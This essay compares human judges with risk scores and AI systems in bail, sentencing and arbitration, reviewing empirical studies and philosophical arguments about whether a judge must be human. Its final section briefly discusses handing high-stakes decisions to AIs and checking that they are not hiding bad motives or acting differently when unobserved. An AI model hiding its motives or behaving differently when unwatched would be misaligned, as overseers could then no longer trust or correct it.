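Judges who can see a risk score might do better than judges or scores alone, by following the score in ordinary cases and departing from it when it has missed something. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tested this in a large mid-Atlantic city that had long used a risk tool. Judges there may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime, so it is fair to grade them on how well they predict those outcomes.

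A judge might overrule the score because she prefers to release more people, which is a difference in values rather than a mistake. To rule out this explanation, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If she released 70 percent of defendants, they asked how many of the 70 percent the algorithm rated safest would have failed. Some of those defendants had been detained, so the researchers estimated how they would have behaved if released by comparing judges of differing leniency who had received similar cases.

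On average, overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and nearly 70 percent did no better than random overrides would have. The 10 percent of judges who did better than the algorithm also made fairer decisions.

The skilled and less skilled judges had similar politics, experience and demographic backgrounds, though the skilled ones were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Both groups overruled the algorithm about as often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. Less skilled judges gave too much weight to things like an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk people after another defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release, with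 no detectable improvement in results. In a survey, the skilled judges said they paid more attention to mental health, substance abuse and what a defendant could afford, while the less skilled ones said they put far more weight on demographic factors such as race.

The average result fits an older finding that adding human review to even a simple statistical tool tends to increase mistakes. In Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, Huq traces this finding to a 1954 work by the psychologist Paul Meehl. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, is the broadest modern test. It pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with an AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to improve results when the people were better alone and worsen them when the AI was.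 The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so the systems are old, but the pattern gives no reason to expect that a better AI would make human overrides more useful.

### Two trials of the same score

In a randomised trial of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the cases in which a judge would see the score. The first analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found little overall effect on decisions, but some signs that the score made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with men rated as risky.

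In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analyzed 1,891 cases from the same trial, using data that were still interim. Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's rate of agreement with it from about 70 percent of cases to 75, but did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Following the PSA automatically would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge, because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have stayed out of trouble. A language model also did worse than the judge, but models have improved so much since 2024 that this result is weak evidence about current ones.

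The Dane County study and the study of overrides measured different things, so their seemingly contradictory results are not directly comparable. Without the score, the Dane County judge required cash bail in about 25 percent of cases, while the PSA would have recommended it in about 36 percent. Only 5 percent of defendants had a new violent arrest, so almost any stricter rule would produce more needless bail. Angelova and colleagues removed such differences in strictness by holding the release rate fixed. The PSA's poor result may therefore reflect the county's rules for turning scores into recommendations more than the scores themselves.

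A second trial of the PSA, in four Utah counties, had the reverse pattern. Judges were harsher than the PSA's recommendations, and seeing the score made their decisions slightly more lenient. Imai and colleagues analysed 9,855 cases from the trial. When judges did not see the PSA, it would have recommended release without cash bail for about 66 percent of defendants, but the judges released 18 percent on those terms. Judges who did see it released about 24 percent that way.

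Whether that was an improvement depends on how bad one thinks cash bail is compared with a new crime, just as the bank's choice depends on how bad wrongful refusals are compared with defaults. Imai and colleagues varied these weights and found that the more cash bail counts as a harm in itself, the stronger the case for showing judges the PSA. For some combinations of weights, they could not tell from the data whether showing it was better.

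Utah also shows how little a human decision can involve. The judges decided online from the charges, any criminal history they looked up, and the arresting officer's one- or two-paragraph description of the arrest. There was no hearing, and neither the defendant nor a lawyer could say anything. Requiring a human to make this decision therefore doesn't guarantee the defendant a chance to speak to that person.

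### Why the errors cannot be equal

Even a more accurate system may make more mistakes about one group than another. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that in Broward County, Florida, COMPAS was far more likely to wrongly label Black defendants than white defendants as high-risk, and more likely to wrongly label white defendants as low-risk. The company that makes COMPAS disputed this, and defenders of the system pointed out that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

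Both sides could be right. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved that no score can meet three fairness conditions at once unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate, which is the share of people who fail. The first condition is calibration, which means that in each group, 60 percent of the people given a 60 percent risk fail. The second is that people who would fail get the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who would not fail also get the same average score in both groups.

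An invented example shows the conflict. A score labels people "high" or "low" risk, and 60 percent of the high group and 10 percent of the low group fail. The score is calibrated, so these rates hold in both group A and group B, which have 1,000 people each. In group A 400 people would fail, and in group B 200 would.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high | 600 (360 fail) | 200 (120 fail) |
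| Rated low | 400 (40 fail) | 800 (80 fail) |
| Wrongly rated high, among those who would not fail | 240 of 600 (40%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| Wrongly rated low, among those who would fail | 40 of 400 (10%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |

Among people who would not reoffend, those in group A are four times as likely to be rated "high" risk as those in group B, even though a "high" rating means the same chance of reoffending in both groups.

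The general proof is short. Let p be a group's base rate, y the average score of its members who would fail, and x the average score of those who would not. If the score is calibrated, the average score over the whole group equals p:

(1 − p)x + py = p, so x = (1 − y) × p/(1 − p).

Treating the groups alike requires x and y to be the same for both. But if p differs between the groups, so does p/(1 − p), and x can be the same only if 1 − y is zero. Then y is 1 and x is 0, which means the predictions are perfect.

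Kleinberg and colleagues say that the proof holds equally for human decision-makers, so a judge whose private estimates were calibrated would produce the same unequal errors. Those errors would be harder to detect, because a judge does not write down a percentage for each defendant. A court could use different cut-offs for the two groups to even out the errors, but it would then treat people with the same risk differently. Part of the difference in base rates may reflect where police make arrests, which would distort the estimates of a judge who relies on arrest records as much as it distorts a model's.

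Human discretion can introduce disparities of its own. Federal judges once had to follow sentencing guidelines that, much like a points formula, turned the offence and the criminal record into a range of months. In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory. Crystal Yang's *Free at Last?* (2015) found that the gap between Black and white defendants' sentences then grew by almost two months. Starr and Rehavi's *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity* (2013), which examined the role of prosecutors' charging decisions, found no evidence of such an increase. The comparison with risk scores is loose because the guidelines did not predict behaviour. But the dispute is over whether discretion widened the gap, so it offers little support for the idea that returning decisions to human judges would fix disparities.

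A risk score can also create an unintended disparity when judges use it. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes an experiment in which judges read about invented defendants, sometimes with an estimate of the risk of reoffending. With the estimate, the chance that they would jail a wealthy defendant fell from 59.5 to 44.4 percent, while the chance for a poor defendant rose from 45.8 to 61.2 percent. Checking the tool for bias would not have revealed this, because the difference arose from how the judges responded to the estimate.

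### What the judge's errors cost

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 defendants would fail if released, and that a judge and a system each detain 300.

| | Judge | System |
|---|---|---|
| Detained, would have failed | 90 | 135 |
| Detained needlessly | 210 | 165 |
| Released and fail | 110 | 65 |
| Released and do not fail | 590 | 635 |

Detaining 300 people at random would catch 60 of those who would fail, so the judge does better than chance, and the system does better than the judge. Leaving the decision to the judge results in 45 more needless detentions and 45 more failures. If each detention lasts 30 days, those 45 detentions add up to 1,350 days of lost liberty, or 1.35 days per defendant. To justify leaving the decision to the judge, R, the weight someone gives to having a human decide, must outweigh both the lost days and the additional failures.

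The average loss of 1.35 days in jail per defendant comes from a net 45 people who lose 30 days each, which is long enough to lose a job or a flat. A defendant might well accept 1.35 extra days in return for a judge who listens, but he actually faces a higher risk of losing all 30. If he would have behaved well, his chance of needless detention is 26 percent with the judge and 21 percent with the system. He would have to value the judge's decision enough to accept that difference, and the public would have to accept 45 extra failures, some of them crimes against people who had no say.

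### When should a judge defer?

If the system is more accurate than the judge, the simplest policy is for the judge to always follow it. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, calls the argument for this the track-record argument: someone who is right less often than an authority does best to adopt the authority's view outright, because mixing in their own opinion only brings back their mistakes.

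Suppose the judge in the example releases 40 people whom the system would detain and detains 40 whom it would release. If the judge picks both groups at random, about 18 of the 40 released will fail, because the failure rate among people the system would detain is 45 percent. Only about 4 of the 40 newly detained would have failed. The same number of people are in jail, but there are about 14 more failures and 14 more needless detentions.

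Lange nevertheless rejects complete deference. A system can miss facts that its user knows, and its good record may persuade users that it has already considered them. If it gives no reasons, a user who drops their own has no way to notice when it goes wrong. Lange would treat the output as strong evidence to weigh with everything else, and would withhold or reconsider deference in four situations:

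- The case falls outside the field in which someone has validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise, the user should defer to the score. By this standard, the Wisconsin court was right to be wary of a tool that nobody had validated in Wisconsin, but a good validation study there would remove that reason for caution.

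The last condition is harder to apply at a bail hearing. Almost every judge knows something that the score leaves out, such as how the defendant behaved in court, so almost every override could meet the condition. Angelova and colleagues' results suggest that most judges' private information makes their decisions worse. Judges need to know whether that information has helped them in the past, which they can't reliably tell by introspection.

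Courts could record overrides and their results to find out which judges' overrides reduce errors. They could then leave those judges more discretion and require the rest to give specific reasons for overrides, such as a health problem that explains missed court dates. This would take years of data, and judges may resent having their release decisions graded. A defendant's access to human discretion would also depend on which judge got the case. The quality of that discretion already depends on the judge, but defendants aren't told whether their judge's overrides reduce errors.

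### Judged by what other people did

Even if the system is more accurate, provides explanations and treats groups as fairly as the mathematics allows, a defendant may object that the court is jailing him because of what other people did. Risk tools compare a person with records of people "like" them, as *Precision justice* puts it. His next court date has not happened yet, and whether he attends is up to him.

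Schultz (2026), in *Can Algorithms Really Treat Us Fairly?*, bases this objection on John Rawls's idea of citizens as free and equal. Treating people as free means regarding them as able to form, revise and pursue their own aims, and as people whose claims others should take seriously. Schultz asks in what sense a court has treated a defendant as free if it denies him bail because an algorithm puts the chance of flight at 75 percent. *Old Facts, New Beginnings* (2021) draws on Hannah Arendt's concept of natality, the human power to begin something new. A model built from old records will not account for a defendant's decision to live differently unless something in his data reflects it.

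The strongest form of the objection is about promises. When a defendant tells the court that he will come back, the judge can take this as a promise only if she regards him as someone who can bind himself by giving his word. A statistical tool can count the statement only as something that people with his record often say. Improving the tool's calibration or accuracy would not change this, and so would not answer the objection.

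But human judges generalise too. A judge who doubts a man's promise to appear because he has missed three court dates is relying on how other people with such records behaved. If she believes him because he seems sincere, she is relying on what sincerity looked like in other people. She may also generalise badly, like the judges who detained low-risk defendants after someone unrelated to them was arrested for a violent crime. *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law* proposes testing whether judges attend to the individual at all by measuring how well their decisions can be predicted before they hear the case. If the predictions are accurate, the hearing probably made little difference.

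Predicting what someone will do does not deny that they are free. A woman who lends money to a friend because he has always paid her back predicts that he will repay her, and trusts him to do so of his own accord. Schultz admits that a judge who only repeats the algorithm's output does not meet the objection, and that any further reasons the judge gives must also treat the defendant as free. A judge who concludes, without an algorithm, that a defendant will run because he has run before does not obviously meet that standard.

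The objection therefore applies more to jailing people on predictions than to letting machines make the predictions. Someone who accepts it should want courts to detain fewer people, or to offer help instead. The more skilled judges in Angelova and colleagues' study more often required treatment or counselling instead of money. Under bail law, judges must decide whether the defendant will return and stay out of trouble, and nobody can do that without generalising. Punishment for a past crime raises different issues, because it depends on what this person did.

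People who ask to be judged as individuals may also be asking the court to consider more of the facts, such as a hospital stay that explains two missed hearings. As with the loan applicant's missed payment, their concern is accuracy, which is a reason to prefer whichever judge or system uses such facts best.

The demand is more pressing at a parole hearing. COMPAS relies largely on criminal history, and a prisoner who has spent 20 years changing his life cannot reduce the number of times police arrested him in his youth. A parole board can hear what he has done since. But if prisoners who complete training, stop drinking or grow older reoffend less, a score that ignores these changes is also inaccurate, and its designers should include them. Human judgement would then matter most for a prisoner whose change appears in no record, and the board would need to be able to tell him apart from prisoners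 who falsely claim to have changed.

Part of the objection remains, because having another person accept one's promise may be valuable apart from its effect on the decision. If so, R is above zero for bail and parole. Utah's defendants did not have that opportunity, since no judge heard them. In the example, the judge disbelieves 210 people who would have kept their word, 45 more than the system would have detained. Anyone who values trust between the court and the defendant has to count that difference too.

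## Criminal verdicts and sentences: whether the judge must be human

Unlike a bail judge, who estimates what someone will do, a criminal court decides what someone has done and, if it finds him guilty, blames him for it. Suppose a man breaks a stranger's jaw and a court sends him to prison for three years. A quarantine order could confine him for just as long, but the prison sentence also condemns him on behalf of everyone who lives under the same law.

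The case for requiring a human decision-maker is strongest when the decision condemns someone. Few people mind who does a calculation as long as it is right, but blame seems to depend on who is blaming. People resent blame from a hypocrite even when they deserve it, and it isn't obvious that a machine can blame anyone. Tasioulas, in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, cites the view of Antony Duff and other legal philosophers that a criminal trial calls a person to account, and that this is valuable apart from establishing who did what. A system that determined guilt perfectly might still fail to call the defendant to account.

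### The same cases for judges and language models

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the language model GPT-4o an appeal that earlier researchers had put to 31 American federal judges. The case, about fictional war crimes, came in four versions that varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Sympathy for the defendant, which is legally irrelevant, influenced the judges. GPT-4o was not influenced by it and followed precedent, as students had in the original experiment. Posner and Saran tried different prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges, but none worked.

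It is hard to say who did better. The model followed the law more closely than the judges did, but so did the students, and Posner and Saran think most people would agree that the students weren't qualified to be judges. A judge who feels for a defendant may have noticed something that the rules leave out. But she may simply like him, and then apply the law more strictly to a defendant she doesn't like.

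The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* covers an April 2026 lecture in which Posner described a further experiment. Participants had to work out which jurisdiction's law applied to a complicated dispute. The human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes.

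*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, the study closest to a criminal court, compared the sentences that 123 retired judges and three families of models (GPT, Gemini and Claude) gave in two fictional cases involving rape and violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges'.

Consistency matters a great deal to defendants, because the length of a prison term shouldn't depend on which judge hears the case. Tasioulas cites an extreme example from the American asylum system, where officials assigned applications to judges at random. One judge admitted 5 percent of applicants and another admitted 88 percent.

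But a judge can be consistent and still be wrong. Suppose the right sentence for an offence is six years, and five judges would give four, five, six, seven and eight. Their sentences are off by 1.2 years on average. A model that always gives eight years is consistent, but it is off by two years every time. The sentencing study used the judges' average as its benchmark for accuracy. That is sensible when nobody knows the correct sentence, but it cannot show whether judges as a group are too harsh.

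The models in these experiments worked from written materials, so the results are good evidence of how well they apply law to settled facts. The results are much weaker evidence of how well the models can judge whether a witness is telling the truth, which decides many trials.

### Who signs the result

Private arbitration, in which the parties to a dispute agree to be bound by a private decision-maker's ruling, has gone further than the courts. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association and its international branch, AAA-ICDR (2025), began offering an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. Both parties must opt in. They check that the system has understood their submissions before it drafts an award. A human arbitrator revises the draft if necessary and authorises it.

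Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* reports that the association expects a typical small case to take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75. In trials, the product reportedly cut costs by at least 35 percent. Troutman's *The AI Arbitrator* stresses that it is "not a robot judge", because the human arbitrator stays responsible for the decision.

Other vendors offer systems that decide cases without a human. In *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It*, Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025) advertise Arbitrus, which they say automates private arbitration and cuts its cost from $100,000 to a flat $10,000. They also say it already performs as well as human arbitrators, but they have a financial interest in that claim because they sell the product.

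A signature does not show how much of the decision the signer made. A Canadian court set aside an arbitration award because of overreliance on AI, and Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect such reliance when an award contains no glaring errors.

Public courts officially leave the decision to judges. Legal Tech Monitor's *In Opinion Footnote, 5th Circuit Calls Out Trial Judges AI Use* (2026) quotes the federal appeals judge Edith Jones, who used a senator's words to write that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment". In practice, it is less clear how much judges decide themselves. Most federal judges use AI in some way, according to surveys that Posner mentioned in his lecture. Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, cites a study of courts in Shenzhen, China, where judges revise AI-generated opinions. European law classifies AI for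 the justice system as high-risk, and the Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?* predicts that this will slow its spread somewhat.

Arbitration is a poor guide to criminal courts, even when it works well, because criminal defendants don't choose who decides their case and can be imprisoned for years. When two building firms use arbitration to get a quick answer about an unpaid invoice, they have chosen their decision-maker, and the loser only has to pay.

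### Bearing the weight of a sentence

The philosopher Christine Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that something goes wrong when a machine sentences such a man even if human experts would agree with the sentence. The argument uses Stephen Darwall's idea of recognition respect, which means giving proper weight, in deciding how to act, to the fact that someone is a person. People are entitled to it whatever they have done, so it differs from admiration, which they have to earn. The argument runs roughly as follows:

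1. A judge has duties to the particular defendant in her court, and these include recognition respect.
2. When a decision will transform someone's life, recognition respect requires somebody to bear its moral weight. She must endorse the decision for this person, knowing what it will mean for him, and take responsibility for it.
3. Only a moral agent can do that.
4. AI systems are not moral agents in the required sense.
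5. So a sentence from an AI system denies the defendant recognition respect, even if it is the correct sentence.

Susienka's argument applies when there has been no mistake, whereas the usual worry about accountability is that nobody will be held responsible for one. On this argument, a human signature may not be enough, because a judge who reads out a system's sentence has not necessarily made it her own, and she has good reasons not to depart from it. Susienka quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung's warning that people in this position can become "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for a system they only partly control.

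Susienka adds that outsourcing such judgments harms the people who outsource them. Judges and citizens who regularly confront what the law does to particular people keep asking whether the law is right. If they stop, they may lose the sense that the law is their responsibility.

The questionable claim is that recognition respect requires somebody to bear the weight. Darwall's definition concerns how people deliberate, and people deliberate when they design a sentencing system as well as when they use it. Legislators might spend months considering what three years in prison does to a man and his children, and then adopt a system that reflects their conclusions. They would have given weight to the fact that defendants are persons. Susienka could answer that they never considered this particular defendant, and that he is owed the attention of someone who did. Many people do seem to want this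 from a court, but the answer assumes that he is owed it in addition to a fair sentence, which is what the argument was meant to establish.

Many human judges would also fail the requirement. A judge with 40 cases on her list may pass the usual sentence for assault without thinking much about the man in front of her. If a statute fixes the sentence, she may think it unjust and impose it anyway. On Susienka's view both defendants have a complaint. This is consistent but awkward for anyone who wants a legal rule, because a law that requires a human judge can't also require her to feel the weight of what she does.

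A hurried human hearing can be worse than none. Huq points out that an official who hears about a welfare claimant's failings may dislike the claimant. This applies with more force to a defendant in a crowded courtroom, where a stranger reads his worst act aloud. Only a being able to respect him can show him contempt. Susienka accepts that someone from a group that courts have long mistreated might prefer an AI judge, and does not want to stop people from having one.

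That concession makes Susienka's position milder than a ban, but it raises a difficulty. If the defendant is owed a human judge, he can waive that right, as he can waive others. But if outsourcing also harms judges and citizens, a defendant who chooses the machine can waive only his own claim.

### Answering for the decision

Tasioulas's argument concerns appeal judges, who apply law to given facts, but much of it carries over to sentencing. It starts from the rule of law, which he understands narrowly as a set of formal requirements. Laws should be public, clear, stable and general, for instance, and officials should decide cases according to them. AI might seem well suited to that last requirement, since a machine doesn't get tired, take bribes or sulk about a football result. Tasioulas argues that it would still fall short:

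1. The rule of law is valuable mainly because it respects people's rational autonomy, their capacity to weigh reasons and act on their own judgment.
2. Respecting that capacity fully requires more than a decision that happens to match the law. The decision must be made because of the law, by someone who has committed herself to applying it and can answer for having done so.
3. AI systems cannot make such commitments.
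4. So a machine's rulings do not fully achieve the rule of law, even when they match it.

A program can produce the results a rule would give without applying the rule. One program learned to tell wolves from huskies and did well, but researchers found that it was relying on snow in the picture. A sentencing model could likewise predict the right sentence from the names of the lawyers. Another program could then write a sound legal justification for the sentence, but that justification, which Tasioulas compares to fool's gold, would have played no part in the decision.

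Ebrahimi Afrouzi, in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, imagines a creature that predicts, word for word, what a human judge would have written, using only patterns in earlier texts. Suppose it rules, exactly as the judge would have, that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings. If Tom asks why he should pay, the creature can truthfully answer only that some words tend to follow others, which gives him no reason to pay. Ebrahimi Afrouzi concludes that no AI judge could give a valid legal decision, because all AI reasons from correlations.

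The creature lacks reasons because Ebrahimi Afrouzi stipulates that it can do nothing except predict text, which nobody can stipulate about a real system. A neuroscientist could describe a judge's decision entirely in terms of cells and electrical signals, and the judge would still have had legal reasons for it. The test seems to be whether the decision would have changed if the reasons had. Researchers can check that in a language model by altering the precedent and nothing else, and when Posner and Saran did so, GPT-4o's decisions changed and the judges' did not. This counts against the idea that a machine's decisions must be unconnected to the legal reasons for them, though it doesn't prove that the model understands law.

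Eugene Volokh, a law professor, thinks a judge's inner process is irrelevant. In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), which Tasioulas discusses at length, Volokh proposes that a panel of expert lawyers compare opinions written by human judges and by an AI. If the AI's opinions persuade the panel at least as well, it is good enough to be a judge. To the objection that an AI isn't really following rules, Volokh replies, "Rule-following is as rule-following does." He values a judge's oath and sense of responsibility only as means to fair, sound and efficient results.

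When Tasioulas wrote, no system had passed such a test. Posner now says that AI opinions can be difficult to distinguish from human ones. But an opinion can persuade a panel because it misstates the facts, so a defendant would need some assurance that the panel had also checked the record.

The test also doesn't fit the jury, the most admired decision-maker in English and American criminal law. A jury normally gives no reasons for its verdict, so it gives Volokh's panel no opinion to read and doesn't meet Tasioulas's demand for explanation. Anyone who values juries must either think they get the facts right more often than the alternatives or value something about them other than their explanations.

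Cox gives a further reason not to rest the case for human judges on explanation. Judges are often unsure what they ought to do, even when they know all the facts, and philosophers call this normative uncertainty. Suppose a judge must choose between two years and six. She thinks it 60 percent likely that justice requires six years, and 40 percent likely that anything over two would be excessive. She also thinks that an excessive sentence is five times as bad a mistake as a lenient one. If a wrongly lenient sentence counts as 1, the expected cost of each choice is:

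- six years: 0.4 × 5 = 2.0
- two years: 0.6 × 1 = 0.6

The judge rationally chooses a sentence of two years, although she thinks six is more likely to be right. Her written reasons will probably explain why two years is just and leave out her doubts. Although she is honest and conscientious, her explanation doesn't match how she decided. Cox concludes that defenders of human judges can't require a machine's explanation to match how it decided, since good judges don't meet that standard.

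The same uncertainty is also a problem for the other side. Huq and Coglianese say that people have a right to the better decision, whoever makes it, but this assumes that somebody knows what "better" means. Cox points out that building a machine usually requires fixing its objective in advance. An engineer who picked the more likely theory of punishment in the example would build a machine that gave every such offender six years, ignoring how bad the mistake would be if the other theory were true. Cox thinks the important question is whether to settle moral doubts once, in a rule that covers many cases, or separately in each case. A self-driving car needs a rule because it has no time to deliberate, but courts may exist partly to decide hard cases one at a time.

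This is a good argument against sentencing by a fixed formula, but it doesn't show that the judge must be human. Mandatory minimum sentences, which human legislators write, also settle the doubt in advance. A language model can consider each case individually, and Cox notes that engineers are already working on systems that remain uncertain about their own objectives.

The remaining part of Tasioulas's argument concerns answerability. He accepts that people choose the training data, design the system and decide to use it, and that they can answer for those choices. But they answer to everyone affected as a group, whereas a judge answers to each offender for that offender's sentence. The psychologist Mandeep Dhami reports that offenders she has worked with want a human judge even knowing that a human might make more errors, though she would prefer the algorithm herself. Tasioulas takes the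 offenders' wish as a sign of a real value. He does not say how much accuracy should be given up for it, and he thinks the answer will differ between kinds of case.

### Those who judge and those who are judged

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), the legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson looked for a defence of human judgment that would survive even if machines made fewer mistakes. They found it in democratic equality:

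1. In a democracy, citizens govern one another as equals.
2. Equality requires that those who judge others are liable to be judged in the same way.
3. A machine cannot stand trial or go to prison.
4. So a machine should not convict anyone.

The argument's main example, the jury, again draws on the idea of shared self-rule. A juror who sends a man to prison knows that another jury could one day do the same to her.

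The roles of judge and defendant are less reversible than they seem. A foreign visitor or a 16-year-old can be tried by a jury on which neither could sit. The argument still works if it requires only that the judge could become a defendant, not the reverse. But its defenders must then explain why it matters so much that the judge could be tried. One possible reason is that people are more careful with powers that others could use against them. That is a claim about results, and a well-designed machine might be more careful still. Another is that nobody should have power over others from a position of complete safety, which is a claim about equality that better results would not refute.

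A supporter of AI judges could say that citizens remain equal because everyone who votes to introduce the machine can also be sentenced by it, so nobody imposes on others what they escape themselves. That reply is strong where the machine applies the law as written. It is weaker for the jury's power to acquit someone who has plainly broken the law because the jurors think punishing him would be wrong. Voters can't decide in advance whether to follow the law in a case that nobody foresaw. Susienka makes a related point by quoting the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who holds that in a free society every statement of what the law requires also raises the question of whether to follow it.

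### Mercy

Mercy is leniency that goes beyond what justice requires. The man who broke a stranger's jaw might deserve three years, but he has a dying mother, and the judge gives him two. The appeal to mercy can be put like this:

1. A good criminal court is sometimes merciful.
2. Mercy is a free act of compassion by someone who could have insisted on the full punishment.
3. A machine has no compassion.
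4. So a good criminal court needs a human judge.

Some philosophers reject the first premise. Kant, for example, thought mercy towards offenders was, with narrow exceptions, a great injustice. But someone who accepts the premise can still doubt that mercy must be an act of compassion. Tasioulas, who defends a large role for mercy in the law, points out that rules can provide for mercy, as when sentencing guidelines treat an offender's repentance as a reason for leniency. He also denies that departing from a rule to avoid injustice is arbitrary, since there are reasons for doing so and a good judge responds to them. If he is right, a machine that responded to the same reasons would make the same reductions in sentences.

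Judges who rely on compassion can also show mercy to the wrong people. Suppose 100 men face three-year sentences, and 40 of them have circumstances that warrant a year's reduction. A compassionate judge gives the reduction to 25 of the 40, mostly those who speak well or remind her of her son, and to 10 charming men who have no such circumstances. A system that gave it to 35 of the 40 and to none of the other 60 would grant more of the warranted reductions and no unwarranted ones. In the war crimes experiment, too, the judges responded to how the researchers portrayed the defendant.

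A reduced sentence may mean less to a defendant when it comes from a system. A man who gets two years from a system has received what the criteria allow and has nobody to thank, whereas if a judge gives him two years, someone with power over him has chosen to be lenient, and that might change how he sees the court and himself. A court could preserve this difference by letting a system set the maximum sentence and a judge go below it. Charming defendants would still get shorter sentences than they should, but nobody would get a longer one because a judge disliked him.

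### What "dignity" adds

Dignity appears in almost all these arguments, and critics suspect that it adds little to them. The bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued in 2003 that dignity is a useless concept in medical ethics because it means no more than respect for persons or for their autonomy. Huq makes a similar complaint about American constitutional law.

The criticism suggests replacing the word "dignity" with whatever it stands for. When people say that an automated sentence offends dignity, they may mean that it was inaccurate, that the defendant had no chance to speak, that the reasons for it stayed secret, or that the court treated him worse than others. Each complaint has its own remedy, which need not be a human judge. They may also mean the judge's dignity. Tasioulas discusses a passage by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein about officials who feel like cogs in a machine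 when they lose their discretion. As with the loan officer who only clicks "confirm", that loss doesn't give the person being judged a claim to anything.

Susienka cites work arguing that dignity can't be reduced to other values, and prefers a broad conception because it draws attention to several concerns at once. That breadth helps start a discussion but makes the conclusion harder to check, because "dignity" covers both what the defendant is owed and what judges and citizens lose. The argument can be made without the term, since recognition respect has a definition, and one can state and dispute the claim that it requires somebody to bear the weight of a sentence.

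### Two identical sentences

In the strict same-outcome comparison, the man gets three years whether a human judge or an AI system sentences him. Both are equally accurate, give him the same hearing and state the same true reasons. Under these conditions, the arguments no longer all support the same conclusion.

| What the defendant might claim | Does he lose it if the machine decides? | Who could provide it |
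|---|---|---|
| A correct sentence | No | Any accurate decision-maker |
| The real reasons for it | No | Any decision-maker whose stated reasons are its real ones |
| Leniency where the facts call for it | No | Any decision-maker that responds to those facts |
| Mercy as an act of compassion | Yes | A moral agent capable of compassion |
| Someone who bears the weight | Yes | A moral agent |
| Someone who answers to him for the decision | Yes | A moral agent whom others can hold responsible |
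| A judge who is liable to be judged | Yes | A fellow citizen, or at least someone subject to the same law |
| A judge who shares human vulnerability | Yes | A human |

Objections to algorithmic decisions are harder to answer for criminal sentences than for loans. Even if a defendant gets an accurate sentence, a true explanation and a chance to correct mistakes, he can still object that no person has condemned him, and that a process that ends in three years of prison should include someone who does.

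But most of the surviving arguments require the judge to be a moral agent, and only the last requires a human. Susienka argues, as a fallback, that AI has no body like ours, no emotions and no self-consciousness, and that it doesn't share the vulnerability that makes compassion possible. Even if it could bear moral weight, Susienka adds, it would lack the obligations that people have to one another. One reply is that judges acquire their obligations by taking office. A judge who has never met the defendant owes him a fair hearing because she is his judge, and a machine that was a moral agent could presumably take on the same duty.

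Vulnerability is a better candidate for what a judge needs. Someone who has never feared death or missed a child may not grasp what three years away from home means. But a being from another planet could also live among people, age, grieve and be hurt. If it could be a fit judge, then being human matters only as the usual way to share our vulnerability.

Requiring judges to be fellow citizens of the defendant would exclude some humans as well as all present machines. Tasioulas distinguishes the reciprocity among all beings who can act on reasons from the closer kind among members of one political community. The judges of the International Criminal Court try people from countries other than their own. Some governments object to this, but anyone who accepts those trials already thinks that someone from outside the defendant's political community can justly condemn. On that view, shared citizenship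 can make a conviction better but isn't necessary for it.

### If a machine were a moral agent

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) challenges a premise shared by most of the anthropocentric arguments. Adelstein argues that evolution, which has no moral aims, shaped human character, and that people have each virtue only to a limited degree. Developers can build AI with moral aims, so it could in principle become more compassionate, honest and scrupulous than any person. He concludes that humans should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reflect on moral questions and change their values in response to good arguments.

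The essay is about the long-term future and barely mentions courts, but its argument addresses Susienka's concern on her own terms. If the defendant is owed a judge who takes his life seriously, a machine that did so more reliably than people do would give him more of what he is owed.

Adelstein does not think today's systems are ready, and wants strong evidence before the handover that they aren't hiding bad motives. They should also have stable preferences, philosophical skill and a record of good decisions where less is at stake. These conditions are sensible, but a system that met them would still face two difficulties as a judge.

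Good conduct does not prove moral agency. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including that of compassionate judges, so a system could produce the right words without being a moral agent. Volokh would say that this doesn't matter. For anyone who thinks it does, excellent opinions will not be enough evidence, however many there are. Tasioulas asks for the ability to stand back from an option and commit to it for reasons. He denies that current AI has this ability, or that the more general AI researchers expect would have it. Better evidence might come from studying how a system reaches its decisions, and whether it keeps its commitments when doing so is to its disadvantage and nobody is watching.

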